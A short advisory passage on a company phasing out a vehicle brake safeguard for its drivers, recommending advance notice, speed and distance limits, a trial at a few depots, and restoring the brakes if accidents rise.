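Withdrawing a safeguard can be more dangerous than never having introduced it, because agents may still behave as if it protected them. The company should tell drivers well in advance, limit their speed and distance during the change, and start with a few depots. If accidents at those depots rise above their level before the brakes were introduced, the company should restore the brakes and reduce exposure before trying again.
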